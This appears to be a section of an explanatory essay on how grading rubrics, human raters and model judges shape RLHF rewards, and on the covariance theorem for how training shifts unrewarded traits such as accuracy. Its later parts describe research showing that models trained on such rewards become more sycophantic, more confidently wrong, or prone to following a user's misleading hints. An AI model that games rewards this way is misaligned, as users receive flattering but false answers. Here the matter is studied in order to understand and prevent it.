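One way to measure the damage from teaching to a test is to give students a second test of the same subject that nobody has prepared them for. Daniel Koretz, a testing expert at Harvard, is known for making such comparisons. In the book *Measuring Up*, Koretz uses the term "test score inflation" for scores rising much faster on a test with consequences than on one without. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation*, by the blogger Eduwonkette (2008), quotes Koretz's description of it as the "dirty secret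 of high-stakes testing".

For American schools, the second test is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of students. The results have few consequences for schools, so schools have little reason to prepare for it. Education Week (2008) reports Koretz's example of Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's test between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP. Koretz called the state's gains "bogus".

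The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) lists reallocation and coaching among the ways that testing for accountability can narrow what schools teach. Reallocation means moving teaching time from material a test omits to material it samples. For example, if a mathematics test never includes probability, teachers may drop it and spend the time on fractions. Their students get better at fractions, but the higher scores overstate how much they have improved at mathematics overall.

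Coaching means preparing students for incidental features of the test, such as the format of its questions or what its scorers look for, and it can raise scores without teaching any of the subject. Perelman's memorised quotations are an example, and so is inventing evidence because scorers won't check it. Reallocation would be an English teacher no longer teaching students to verify their sources and using the time to practise introductions.

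*Two Watches*, a national study by reardon, Ho and Min (2026), found that state test scores outpace NAEP scores by a small margin on average. It compared two-year changes on the two kinds of test between 2009 and 2024, in reading and mathematics for grades 4 and 8. The change on state tests was more positive by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. Two earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08, one using 26 states in 2003–2005 and the other using four states in the 1990s.

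Scores mostly improved in the same places on both kinds of test. After allowing for measurement error, reardon and colleagues estimated the correlation between the two trends at 0.74 to 0.83. Much of the change in state test scores therefore seems to reflect learning that also shows up elsewhere, and Kentucky in the early 1990s looks like an unusually bad case. Students may also have improved at what the state tests left out, but more slowly, so the gap doesn't mean they got worse at it. NAEP also covers much of the same material as the state tests.

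Researchers disagree about the causes. reardon and colleagues mention teaching to the test, cheating, selective testing of students, and real differences in what the two tests cover. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a dissenting article, criticises researchers who blame high stakes and dismiss cheating by educators as a cause. It calls their evidence scarce and notes that one of the main studies did not name its school district or tests. To the extent that cheating explains the gap, the gap is not evidence of how teachers reallocate their time.

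### The essay introduced in 2016

In July 2012 David Coleman, who was about to become the College Board's president, invited Perelman to discuss his criticisms. The Board announced a new SAT in 2014 and introduced it in 2016. The essay became optional and received a separate score, as PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT* reported. Its time limit doubled to 50 minutes, according to the College Board's *SAT Student Guide*. Students now read a passage and explained how its author built an argument, rather than giving their own opinions on the issue.

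Scorers gave separate marks for reading, analysis and writing, and accuracy counted towards the reading mark. Under the rubric in the College Board's *SAT Essay*, a top-scoring response had to be free of errors of fact or interpretation about the passage. The next level down allowed minor errors but no substantive ones. In the College Board's *SAT Essay Rubric and Sample Essays*, the explanation for one top reading mark includes the absence of factual or interpretive errors.

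Supplying a passage dealt with both practical problems behind the old rule, since students didn't have to remember dates and scorers could check claims against a text they already had. But like GopherCite's raters, the scorers were checking whether claims agreed with a source, not whether the source was right.

The College Board changed the task, the time limit and the scoring at the same time, so counting errors in the old and new essays could not show how much the old rule to disregard factual errors had reduced accuracy.

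The new essay was a regular part of the SAT for only about five years. PrepScholar reports that in January 2021 the College Board announced it would drop the essay after that June, except at schools that chose to include it when giving the SAT during the school day. The College Board's *2024 Student Guide SAT* (2024) told students they would type the essay on a computer, with the same prompt and scoring as before, and its *2025-26 SAT School Day Student Guide* (2025) still has a section on the essay.

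## Whether raters can ignore what they are told to ignore

The argument that accuracy declines depends on raters ignoring accuracy, as the rubric tells them to. Karin Klein, the editorial writer who trained as an SAT essay scorer, found this hard. Psychologists have studied a similar problem called the halo effect, in which one property of a piece of work affects how people rate another.

Through halo effects, a quality that the rubric excludes can still affect a rating, as when a false claim lowers an essay's mark for organisation. Halo effects can also distort the rating of a quality that the rubric includes, as when a confident tone makes a false answer look true. Researchers have mostly used spelling to study the first effect, because they can misspell words in an essay without changing its argument.

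### Graders and bad spelling

*Don't Just Judge the Spelling!* (Jansen, Vögelin et al., 2021) describes two experiments from the 1960s in which graders had to judge a history essay by its content alone. The versions of the essay differed only in spelling, punctuation and grammar. Those with more than three spelling errors per 100 words still got lower marks for content.

A 1972 experiment found no such effect. In it, 480 classroom teachers graded sixteen versions of an exam essay. The content was identical, but the versions ranged from typed to poorly handwritten and from no spelling errors to eighteen. Neither neatness nor spelling significantly affected the grades. If the versions were distributed evenly, 120 teachers graded each level of spelling, so the experiment would very probably have detected an effect of half a standard deviation. Graders may be able to overlook spelling in some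 circumstances, or the effect may be small enough for even a large study to miss.

Rezaei and Lovorn (2010), in *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, tested whether a rubric would keep graders' attention on content. They wrote two answers to a question about economic globalisation. One was polished but didn't properly answer the question. The other addressed every part of the question and cited its sources, but contained 20 deliberate errors in spelling, grammar and structure. Education students, most of them fairly new teachers, and business students each graded one answer out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave 75 points for organisation, synthesis and understanding, 15 for sources, and 10 for writing mechanics.

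With the rubric, the education students gave the polished essay an average of 68.0 and the correct one 58.5, a gap of 9.5 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Without it, the polished essay led by 6.8 points. The business students rated the two almost equally with the rubric, at 58.4 for the polished essay and 59.2 for the correct one, but favored the correct essay by 5.3 points without it. In both groups, the correct essay did relatively worse when graders had a rubric.

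The oddest result is that graders gave the polished essay an average of 8.7 points out of 15 for its citations, though it cited nothing, while the essay with proper citations got 9.3. Mechanics directly accounted for only 2.5 of the 9.4 points between the essays' overall marks, and most of the rest came from organisation, synthesis and understanding. These category figures need some caution because they include 287 gradings of the polished essay, while the two groups supplied only 156.

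Jansen and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which teachers had to assess content only, but the rubric included mechanics, so the experiment shows graders giving mechanics too much weight rather than failing to ignore it. The graders also had no training with the rubric. Rezaei and Lovorn point out that they deliberately made polish and content conflict, although the two usually go together in students' work.

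In a cleaner experiment, Jansen and colleagues took four real essays by secondary school students learning English, two good and two weak, and made two versions of each, one with one spelling or punctuation error per 100 words and one with seven. In their first study, 51 trainee teachers each graded four essays on seven four-level scales, only one of which covered spelling. The table gives the average marks and the effect size, which is the difference expressed in standard deviations.

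| Scale | Few errors | Many errors | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and punctuation | 3.18 | 1.78 | 2.52 |
| Vocabulary | 2.74 | 2.31 | 1.10 |
| Grammar | 2.82 | 2.24 | 0.86 |
| Overall task completion | 2.73 | 2.44 | 0.67 |
| Organisation of paragraphs | 2.78 | 2.46 | 0.57 |
| Support of arguments | 2.84 | 2.64 | 0.32 |
| Introduction and conclusion | 2.72 | 2.55 | 0.29 (not significant) |

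Bad spelling lowered the marks on five of the six scales that should have been unaffected. The effect was largest for vocabulary and grammar, where some overlap is understandable because a misspelt word can look like the wrong word. It was much smaller for arguments, where the real difference in quality between the good and weak essays had an effect of 1.43, over four times that of spelling. On that scale, the trainees were mostly judging the arguments, though spelling had some influence on their marks.

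### Warning raters about the halo effect

In a second study, Jansen and colleagues tried to reduce the contamination. Of 66 new trainees, 30 read a warning that research had found that spelling errors heavily influence how teachers assess texts. The other 36 read only a request to judge in a balanced and fair way.

The warning significantly reduced the halo effect on the scales for support of arguments, vocabulary and overall task completion. It had no significant effect on the marks for grammar, paragraphs, or introductions and conclusions. The clearest improvement was in the marks for arguments, which bad spelling lowered by 0.61 points in the control group and only 0.07 in the warned group. These figures assume that two column headings in the published table are swapped, as the paper's other statistics imply.

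The evidence for the other two improvements is weaker. Jansen and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and neither result would have been significant in the usual two-sided test. But a one-sentence warning is a weak treatment, and a developer who trains raters over weeks and checks their work could probably do better, as the College Board tried to do with its SAT scorers.

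### How much leakage would protect accuracy

Spelling is an imperfect stand-in for factual accuracy, because almost any teacher can see that a word is misspelt, but a grader notices a wrong date only if they know the right one. Errors that raters don't notice can't directly lower their ratings, so raters told to ignore both probably let accuracy affect their ratings less often than spelling. But they may mind a falsehood they notice more than a typing mistake, especially if it could make someone ill.

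Bad spelling lowered essays' scores for argument by 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 7% of the range. If raters using the shortened rice checklist took off the same proportion for the false advice they are supposed to ignore, the wrong answer's reward would fall from 1.0 to 0.93. That is still far above the right answer's 0.4, so training would still favour the wrong answer.

But if all the model's answers are equally direct, practical and warm, they tie on every criterion in the checklist, and only the leak separates right answers from wrong ones. Right answers then score slightly above the average, so training reinforces them. A small leak can therefore protect accuracy when the listed criteria don't distinguish between the answers, but it does little when those criteria strongly favour the wrong ones.

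### When raters do judge accuracy

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied ratings made when raters were free to consider accuracy and when a form asked them about it directly. They first collected ratings of 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides). Four language models of the time wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references.

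One group of crowdworkers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less.

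So accuracy weakly affected the ratings, even though nobody had asked for it. The estimate covers only the factual errors that crowdworkers in the second group marked. If the people giving overall scores missed as many errors as that group did, actual errors lowered scores even less than estimated.

After checking each text for errors, the error-checkers also gave it an overall score. These scores were more closely related to almost every kind of error than the first group's scores were. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for an error primes raters to give it more weight. If so, developers can make accuracy count for more in an overall score just by asking about it first. But part of the difference may arise simply because the error-checkers' marks and scores came from the same people, and someone who overlooks an error won't lower the score for it.

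The form told error-checkers to judge each kind of error separately where possible. For example, correct information that had nothing to do with the request should pass on factuality and fail on relevance. To test whether raters could do this, Hosking and colleagues sometimes swapped in a text that the same model had written for a different request. The swap makes a text irrelevant but doesn't make its facts less true. Raters rightly marked these texts down for relevance, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting didn't get worse. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

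#### Confident answers

A further experiment tested whether tone affects judgements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues had models answer requests under hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, and compared the results with answers written without such an instruction. Other instructions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers rated 1,500 answers, and the three researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

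| Style of answer | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd reported far fewer errors than the experts in every style, and the gap widened as the answers became more confident. The crowd's reported error rate was more than half the experts' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The crowd also ranked the styles in the opposite order to the experts, rating assertive answers the most accurate and cautious ones the least.

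The reversed ranking is less certain than the shortfall. With 300 answers across five styles, there are about 60 per style, so the experts' rates differ by only a few errors and their order could be due to chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 2.2% against 24.6%. The experts also designed the study, and they acknowledge that their judgements are not strictly unbiased. They suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

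The crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check two answers for several kinds of error and give each an overall score. Hosking and colleagues think a trained and properly motivated group of raters could do better.

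Complex language, another sign of expertise, did not mislead the crowd about accuracy the way an assertive tone did. The crowd found errors in about the same share of simple answers (5.1%) as complex ones (4.4%), while the experts found errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones.

These results matter for training because a developer could put accuracy on the rubric, give it a heavy weight, and still reward confidence. On the full rice checklist, correct advice is worth 5 points out of 10. A rater who believes the confident wrong answer gives it all 10 points. The same rater thinks the right answer is wrong and gives it only the 2 points for answering directly. The rewards are 1.0 and 0.2, which favour the wrong answer even more strongly than the checklist without accuracy did.

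Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether raters liked answers because they were assertive or saw good answers as assertive. The study's models are long obsolete and current ones make fewer factual errors, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Raters may well still have the same difficulty, because checking a fluent, confident answer still takes knowledge or time.

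### Model judges and the wording of a criterion

A model judge might follow a rubric more strictly than a person, who can get bored or rush through paid work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test of this on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with rubrics. The test reversed the meaning of a criterion but kept the conversation and the answer the same, so an answer that met the original criterion should have failed the reversed one. The judge reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of the answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama.

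The judge's verdicts apparently depended more on the answer than on the question it was asked about that answer. Some of the failures may be due to bad test items, because a small language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked their quality by hand. But an instruction to disregard accuracy is also only a few words in a prompt, and a judge this insensitive to wording might not follow it.

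Model judges also confuse one quality with another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that these judges often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and that they mix up qualities such as fluency and relevance. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model's scores for one quality of a summary can agree better with people's scores for a different quality than with their scores for that same quality.

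Formatting can sway a model judge too. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The share of pairs in which the judge preferred markdown exceeded the share in which it preferred plain prose by 40 to 76 percentage points for four judges, and by 10 points for GPT-4o.

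The four biased judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average. Some preference for formatting might be reasonable, since it can make an answer easier to read. This test used a minimal prompt with no criteria, so it shows that judges can favor formatting when a rubric doesn't mention it, but not how well they would follow an instruction to ignore it.

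Longer answers had a more varied effect. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was roughly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. One judge's bias may therefore be weak evidence of another's. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including one towards assertive language, and found that most judges had severe biases of many kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model for its time, was among those highly susceptible to several.

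In some settings, model judges seem better than people at ignoring an irrelevant quality. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a scoring system based on a language model for tests in which writing skill is usually irrelevant, such as tests of judgement in difficult situations. Spelling mistakes noticeably affected its scores only when more than 30% of the characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies had found large effects of spelling on human raters. Spelling may be unusually easy for a language model to ignore, however, because it can presumably read misspelt text with little effort. The sophistication of the writing also had fairly little effect on the system's scores, but it heavily penalised answers that were off topic.

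### An audit of halo effects in model judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, directly compared model judges with trained people. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese essays written for Brazil's national secondary school exam, giving each essay five sub-scores. Eleven of the models also graded 1,400 English essays from a public collection, each of which two trained people had already graded.

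Sub-scores can be correlated for good reasons, because strong writers tend to do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the judge. The differences between actual and predicted scores are called residuals. If a judge's residuals for an essay tend to be all high or all low, the judge's general impression of the essay is probably affecting the sub-scores. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different criteria.

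The planned comparison suggested that models had a stronger halo effect than people. Their average correlation was 0.264 on the Brazilian essays, against 0.148 for trained people on two sets of the English essays. The difference of 0.116 exceeded the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the models and people had graded different essays, by different criteria, in different languages. The human average also combined correlations close to zero on one set of English essays with correlations of 0.26 on the other.

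Sunkavalli then had the models grade those English essays on the same criteria as the people, and analysed all the scores together. This reversed the result. The models' median correlation was now lower than either human grader's on both sets: 0.19 against 0.36 and 0.47 on one, and 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59 on the other.

The reversal doesn't settle the question either. The human graders' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed people alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis, even though their scores hadn't changed. One likely reason is that most of the scores used to estimate each essay's quality came from the models. If a person thought an essay was better than the models did, all of that person's residuals for the essay would be high, which would look like a halo effect even if the person was right.

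Sunkavalli also ran the second comparison only after seeing the first result, and acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted it. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the halo effect is stronger in models than in trained people, and leaves the question open until someone repeats the matched comparison with a pre-registered plan.

### Judging one criterion at a time

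According to the same audit, developers can reduce the halo effect by asking about each criterion separately. When Sunkavalli sent each of the five criteria to the judge in its own request, the median correlation between residuals fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six cheap models tested. This comparison used the same essays and models throughout, so it avoids the problems of comparing models with people, but it was not pre-registered.

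*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports a similar problem. Model judges scored an answer about the same on every criterion even when it was objectively weaker on some, especially with scoring rubrics for work such as creative writing. Judging each criterion independently reduced the problem but took more computation, and scores on criteria that overlapped in meaning still affected each other.

Reducing halo effects doesn't necessarily make verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three model judges assess answers one criterion at a time, partly to avoid halo effects, and then repeated the assessments with the whole rubric in one request. They were testing whether cheaper classifiers could replace such judges, and they reached the same conclusions with both methods. They didn't measure halo effects, but the comparison would probably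 have changed if separate requests had made the judges far more accurate.

With a narrowed rubric, scoring each criterion in a separate request could make things worse, because a judge asked only whether an answer has a warm tone has little room to mark it down for being dangerous. Separate requests make the tone score a better measure of tone, but they can also remove some of the protection that tone scores accidentally gave accuracy.

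Separate requests also can't correct a mistaken judgement of accuracy. If a confident answer convinces the judge, it will convince them whether they consider accuracy alone or with everything else.

### Training on labels collected under different instructions

Differences between instructions matter for training only if they carry over to the trained model. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with simple classifiers, which sort images or texts into categories. They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. For each rule, they collected 2,000 images or texts.

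For each item, twenty people reported which of three features it had, such as high sugar content in a meal. Any of the three would break the rule, but these people didn't know that. Another twenty people read the rule and decided whether the item broke it. Logically, the two methods should give the same answers, but more items counted as violations when people only reported features. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 for clothes and comments. Explaining the setting to the people who reported features didn't remove the difference.

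Balagopalan and colleagues then trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted people's direct judgements about rule violations. Classifiers trained on the feature reports found too many violations and were less accurate, by about as much as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been randomly corrupted. On the online comments, changing the labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%. So changing what people think they are judging can change the trained model, even when the items stay the same.

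In a similar experiment with a chatbot, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *AIR*) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model judge answers under six different prompts, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of judgements. They used direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Each training run used the same requests and the same number of pairs.

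The simplest prompt, which asked the judge to score one answer at a time without any guidelines, gave the best results, raising the trained model's average across five benchmarks from 34.0 to 43.5. The most elaborate prompt, which had the judge compare two answers using detailed guidelines and explain its scores, gave the worst, at 40.3. Some of that gap comes from comparing answers in pairs, since a simple prompt for pairs averaged 41.5. The average was also 0.9 points lower with detailed guidelines than with general ones in a similar prompt. He et al. suggest that a detailed checklist restricts what the judge considers.

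That explanation fits the idea that a judge given little guidance will consider unlisted qualities. But the differences are small, and several of the benchmarks use model judges, which may share the preferences of the judge used for training. LiveBench instead checks answers against known solutions. On it, the model scored 24.3 before training, 26.4 after training with the simplest prompt, and between 22.9 and 23.8 after training with the four prompts that added guidelines or explanations.

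Neither study told raters to ignore a quality that users wanted. A direct test would collect two sets of ratings for the same answers, one with an instruction to ignore factual errors and one without, and train a model on each set. Researchers using the method from He and colleagues would need to add only a sentence to the judge's prompt and a separate measure of accuracy before and after training.

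## When training changes a quality that the reward does not count

Training can change the accuracy of a model's answers even if raters and model judges ignore accuracy completely. Step 4 of the argument is that, among the answers the model can give, those that earn more reward are less often accurate. This step can be stated exactly in math, and economists have long had a reason to expect that it often holds.

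### The covariance formula

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out to explain why training on human ratings can make models more sycophantic. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their main theorem applies to any property of an answer, including accuracy. It starts from the usual goal of training, which is to raise the average reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model, or base model. If training reached the best possible balance between the two, the trained model would give answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability

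$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability of giving the answer and $r$ is the answer's reward. The number $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, which is larger when the penalty is weaker. The normaliser $Z_x(\beta)$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. At $\beta = 2$, if one answer earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's increases by a factor of about 7.4.

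Now let $g$ be any property of an answer, such as accuracy, scored 1 if the answer is accurate and 0 if not. Training changes the average of $g$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Accuracy therefore rises if the base model's accurate answers tend to have higher values of $e^{\beta r}$ than its other answers, and falls if they tend to have lower values.

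Under light pressure, $\beta$ is small, so $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, the normaliser is close to 1, and the change is approximately $\beta \cdot \mathrm{Cov}(g, r)$. For a yes-or-no property, the sign of this covariance depends only on whether answers with the property have a higher or lower average reward than answers without it. If accurate answers get less reward on average than inaccurate ones, light training makes the model less accurate.

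The comparison is always between answers to the same question. A model may earn more reward on easy questions and also be right more often on them, but that correlation has no effect, because training can't change which questions people ask. Accuracy may rise on some questions and fall on others, and the overall change is the average of these changes.

Developers can also use a reward without any further training. They sample $N$ answers from the base model, score them all, and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$N$. Shapira and colleagues show that this changes the average of $g$ by

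$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

where $U$ is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Sampling more answers increases the pressure, much as raising $\beta$ does.

### A worked example

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and a reward gives an answer 1 point if it sounds confident and 0 otherwise. The base model answers some question accurately 70% of the time. The table shows the results for three mixtures of answers, and for the first mixture again when accurate answers earn an extra 0.5 points.

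| Mixture | Accurate, hedged | Accurate, confident | Wrong, confident | Wrong, hedged | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answers are less accurate | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 62.4% |
| Confident answers are more accurate | 30% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 77.6% |
| Confidence makes no difference | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 70.0% |
| First mixture, with 0.5 points for accuracy | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 81.8% |

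In the first mixture, 60% of confident answers and 80% of hedged answers are right. Training raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 88%, so overall accuracy falls from 70% to 62.4%. The theorem gives the same fall of 7.6 percentage points, because it divides the covariance (−0.319) by the normaliser (4.19). No amount of pressure could take accuracy below 60%, which is the accuracy when every answer is confident.

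The light-pressure approximation works well when $\beta$ is small but not at $\beta = 2$. The covariance between accuracy and reward is −0.05, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation predicts that accuracy falls by 0.5 points, which is almost exact. At $\beta = 2$ it predicts a fall of 10 points, but the true fall is 7.6. Best-of-$N$ has a similar effect to training. If a developer samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random, accuracy is 62.5%.

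A reward for accuracy half as large as the reward for confidence is enough to reverse the decline. An accuracy bonus of about 0.17 points would keep accuracy at 70%. Shapira and colleagues derive a general formula for the smallest correction that stops a bad property from increasing, though they haven't tried it in training.

In the third mixture, confident and hedged answers are equally accurate, so the covariance is zero and accuracy stays at 70% however strong the pressure.

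Accuracy also changes little if the base model is nearly always right. For a yes-or-no property, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base model's accuracy. This product is 0.21 at 70% accuracy and about 0.01 at 99%. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, all of them confident, and the right answers are half confident and half hedged. Training at $\beta = 2$ then lowers accuracy only from 99% to 98.3%, but the number of errors increases by about three-quarters.

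### A test on sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that supported the user's belief and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

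The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and gave the corrections a higher one on the rest. Some of the reward for agreement may have been for a supportive tone instead, because the model wrote the two groups of answers under different instructions and nobody controlled for length or sentiment.

The next test used best-of-$N$ with a different model, which answered without instructions to agree or correct. Picking from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. Some pattern like this was bound to appear, since the same reward model both sorted the questions and picked the answers. The result is still informative because it shows that a preference measured on answers one model wrote under instructions carried over to another model's ordinary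 answers.

The paper also examines how human comparisons produce such a preference. If people's choices fit the standard formula for reward models, the gap in average reward equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing answer to the correcting one. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing. Winning most comparisons therefore isn't enough for a higher average reward, because a few comparisons that an answer is almost certain to lose can outweigh many that it is slightly favored to win. Likewise, if raters let most errors pass but almost always reject the outrageous ones, wrong answers can win more than half of their comparisons and still get less reward on average.

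### Evidence from training runs

The theorem describes an ideal endpoint, but real training proceeds in small steps. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version for a single step, in which the change in a trait equals its covariance with the factor by which the step multiplied each answer's probability. Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population when it tends to accompany whatever helps animals reproduce.

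Soubki and colleagues first simulated training with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each. They used the same reward every time, based only on an answer's quality, and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. It couldn't spread if no answer had it.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding it only for correct answers. Except in one comparison, the questions came with hints from the user, and the researchers varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, they tested the models on 512 questions with wrong hints. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time now followed almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, followed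 hardly any.

The pattern makes sense when you compare following the hint with guessing. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, but one that is right half the time is worth following if you're bad at arithmetic. Although the reward counted only accuracy, the models learned a habit that made them wrong on almost every question with a misleading hint. So even rewarding accuracy preserves it only in the kinds of situation that training covers.

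In every condition, the equation's estimates of how much the habit grew were within 0.033 of the measured changes, on average. But the equation holds by definition for any update, so the close match mainly shows that the researchers had sampled enough answers. The equation explains a change between two versions of a model after the fact and, as Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't forecast the next change.

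Forecasting requires an assumption about how the reward changes probabilities. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts based on how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, and their predictions correlated with the results at 0.79. A similar equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards.

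Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test, reported in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*. They fixed their predictions before training began. They made eight edited versions of a reward model, each valuing features such as headings, lists and closing summaries more or less than the original did. For each edit, they sampled answers from the current model and calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in reward. They then continued training from six starting points, for 54 runs in total.

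Two of the edits made answers so long that many hit the length limit, so Wang and colleagues excluded those two edits under a rule they had set in advance. For the other six, the covariance gave a consistent prediction for 20 of 24 changes in the edited features, and all 20 went in the predicted direction after 200 steps. The covariance also explained 82% of the variation in how much headings, list markers and length changed.

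None of the edits in this experiment targeted length, so it is the closest thing to an excluded quality. Wang and colleagues found that the covariance explained 84% of the changes in length, compared with 7% for a forecast based on how far the score fell when they deleted each edited feature from an answer. Answers with headings tended to be longer, so when a reward model valued headings more, length increased too. A developer who checked only the features on the rubric would have missed the increase in length.

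After 200 steps, the features had also changed by less than a quarter of what the theorem predicts for fully optimised training with a penalty of that size. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

### Why the direction can reverse

A covariance measured at the start may not predict what happens later. Shapira and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ increases, the rate of change in $g$ at any point is its covariance with the reward among the answers the model gives at that point:

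$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$$

As training changes the mixture of answers, this covariance changes too, and it can switch from positive to negative.

Here is an invented case. The base model is right 70% of the time, and every right answer earns 1 point. Half of the wrong answers are blatantly wrong and earn −2, while the other half are subtly wrong but delightful and earn 2. Wrong answers therefore earn 0 on average, less than right ones, which suggests that training should improve accuracy. At first it does:

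| Optimisation pressure ($\beta$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% |
| 0.25 | 72.7% |
| 0.5 | 71.4% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 38.7% |

Light training mostly removes the blatant errors. Once they are rare, most of the remaining wrong answers are the delightful ones, which get a higher reward than the right answers, so further training makes them more common. A developer who checked at $\beta = 0.25$ would conclude that the reward was improving accuracy.

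Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case in which one group of answers always gets a middling reward, while the other usually gets no reward and occasionally gets a very high one. The first group becomes more common under light pressure and the second under strong pressure, because the exponential gives the rare high rewards more weight as pressure increases.

Strong pressure can also make wrong answers common in a model that rarely gave them before training. Suppose 99% of the model's original answers are right and earn 1 point each, while the 1% that are wrong earn 3. At $\beta = 2$, more than a third of the trained model's answers are wrong. A checklist reward limits this effect because it stays between 0 and 1. At the same pressure, training could then multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by at most 7.4.

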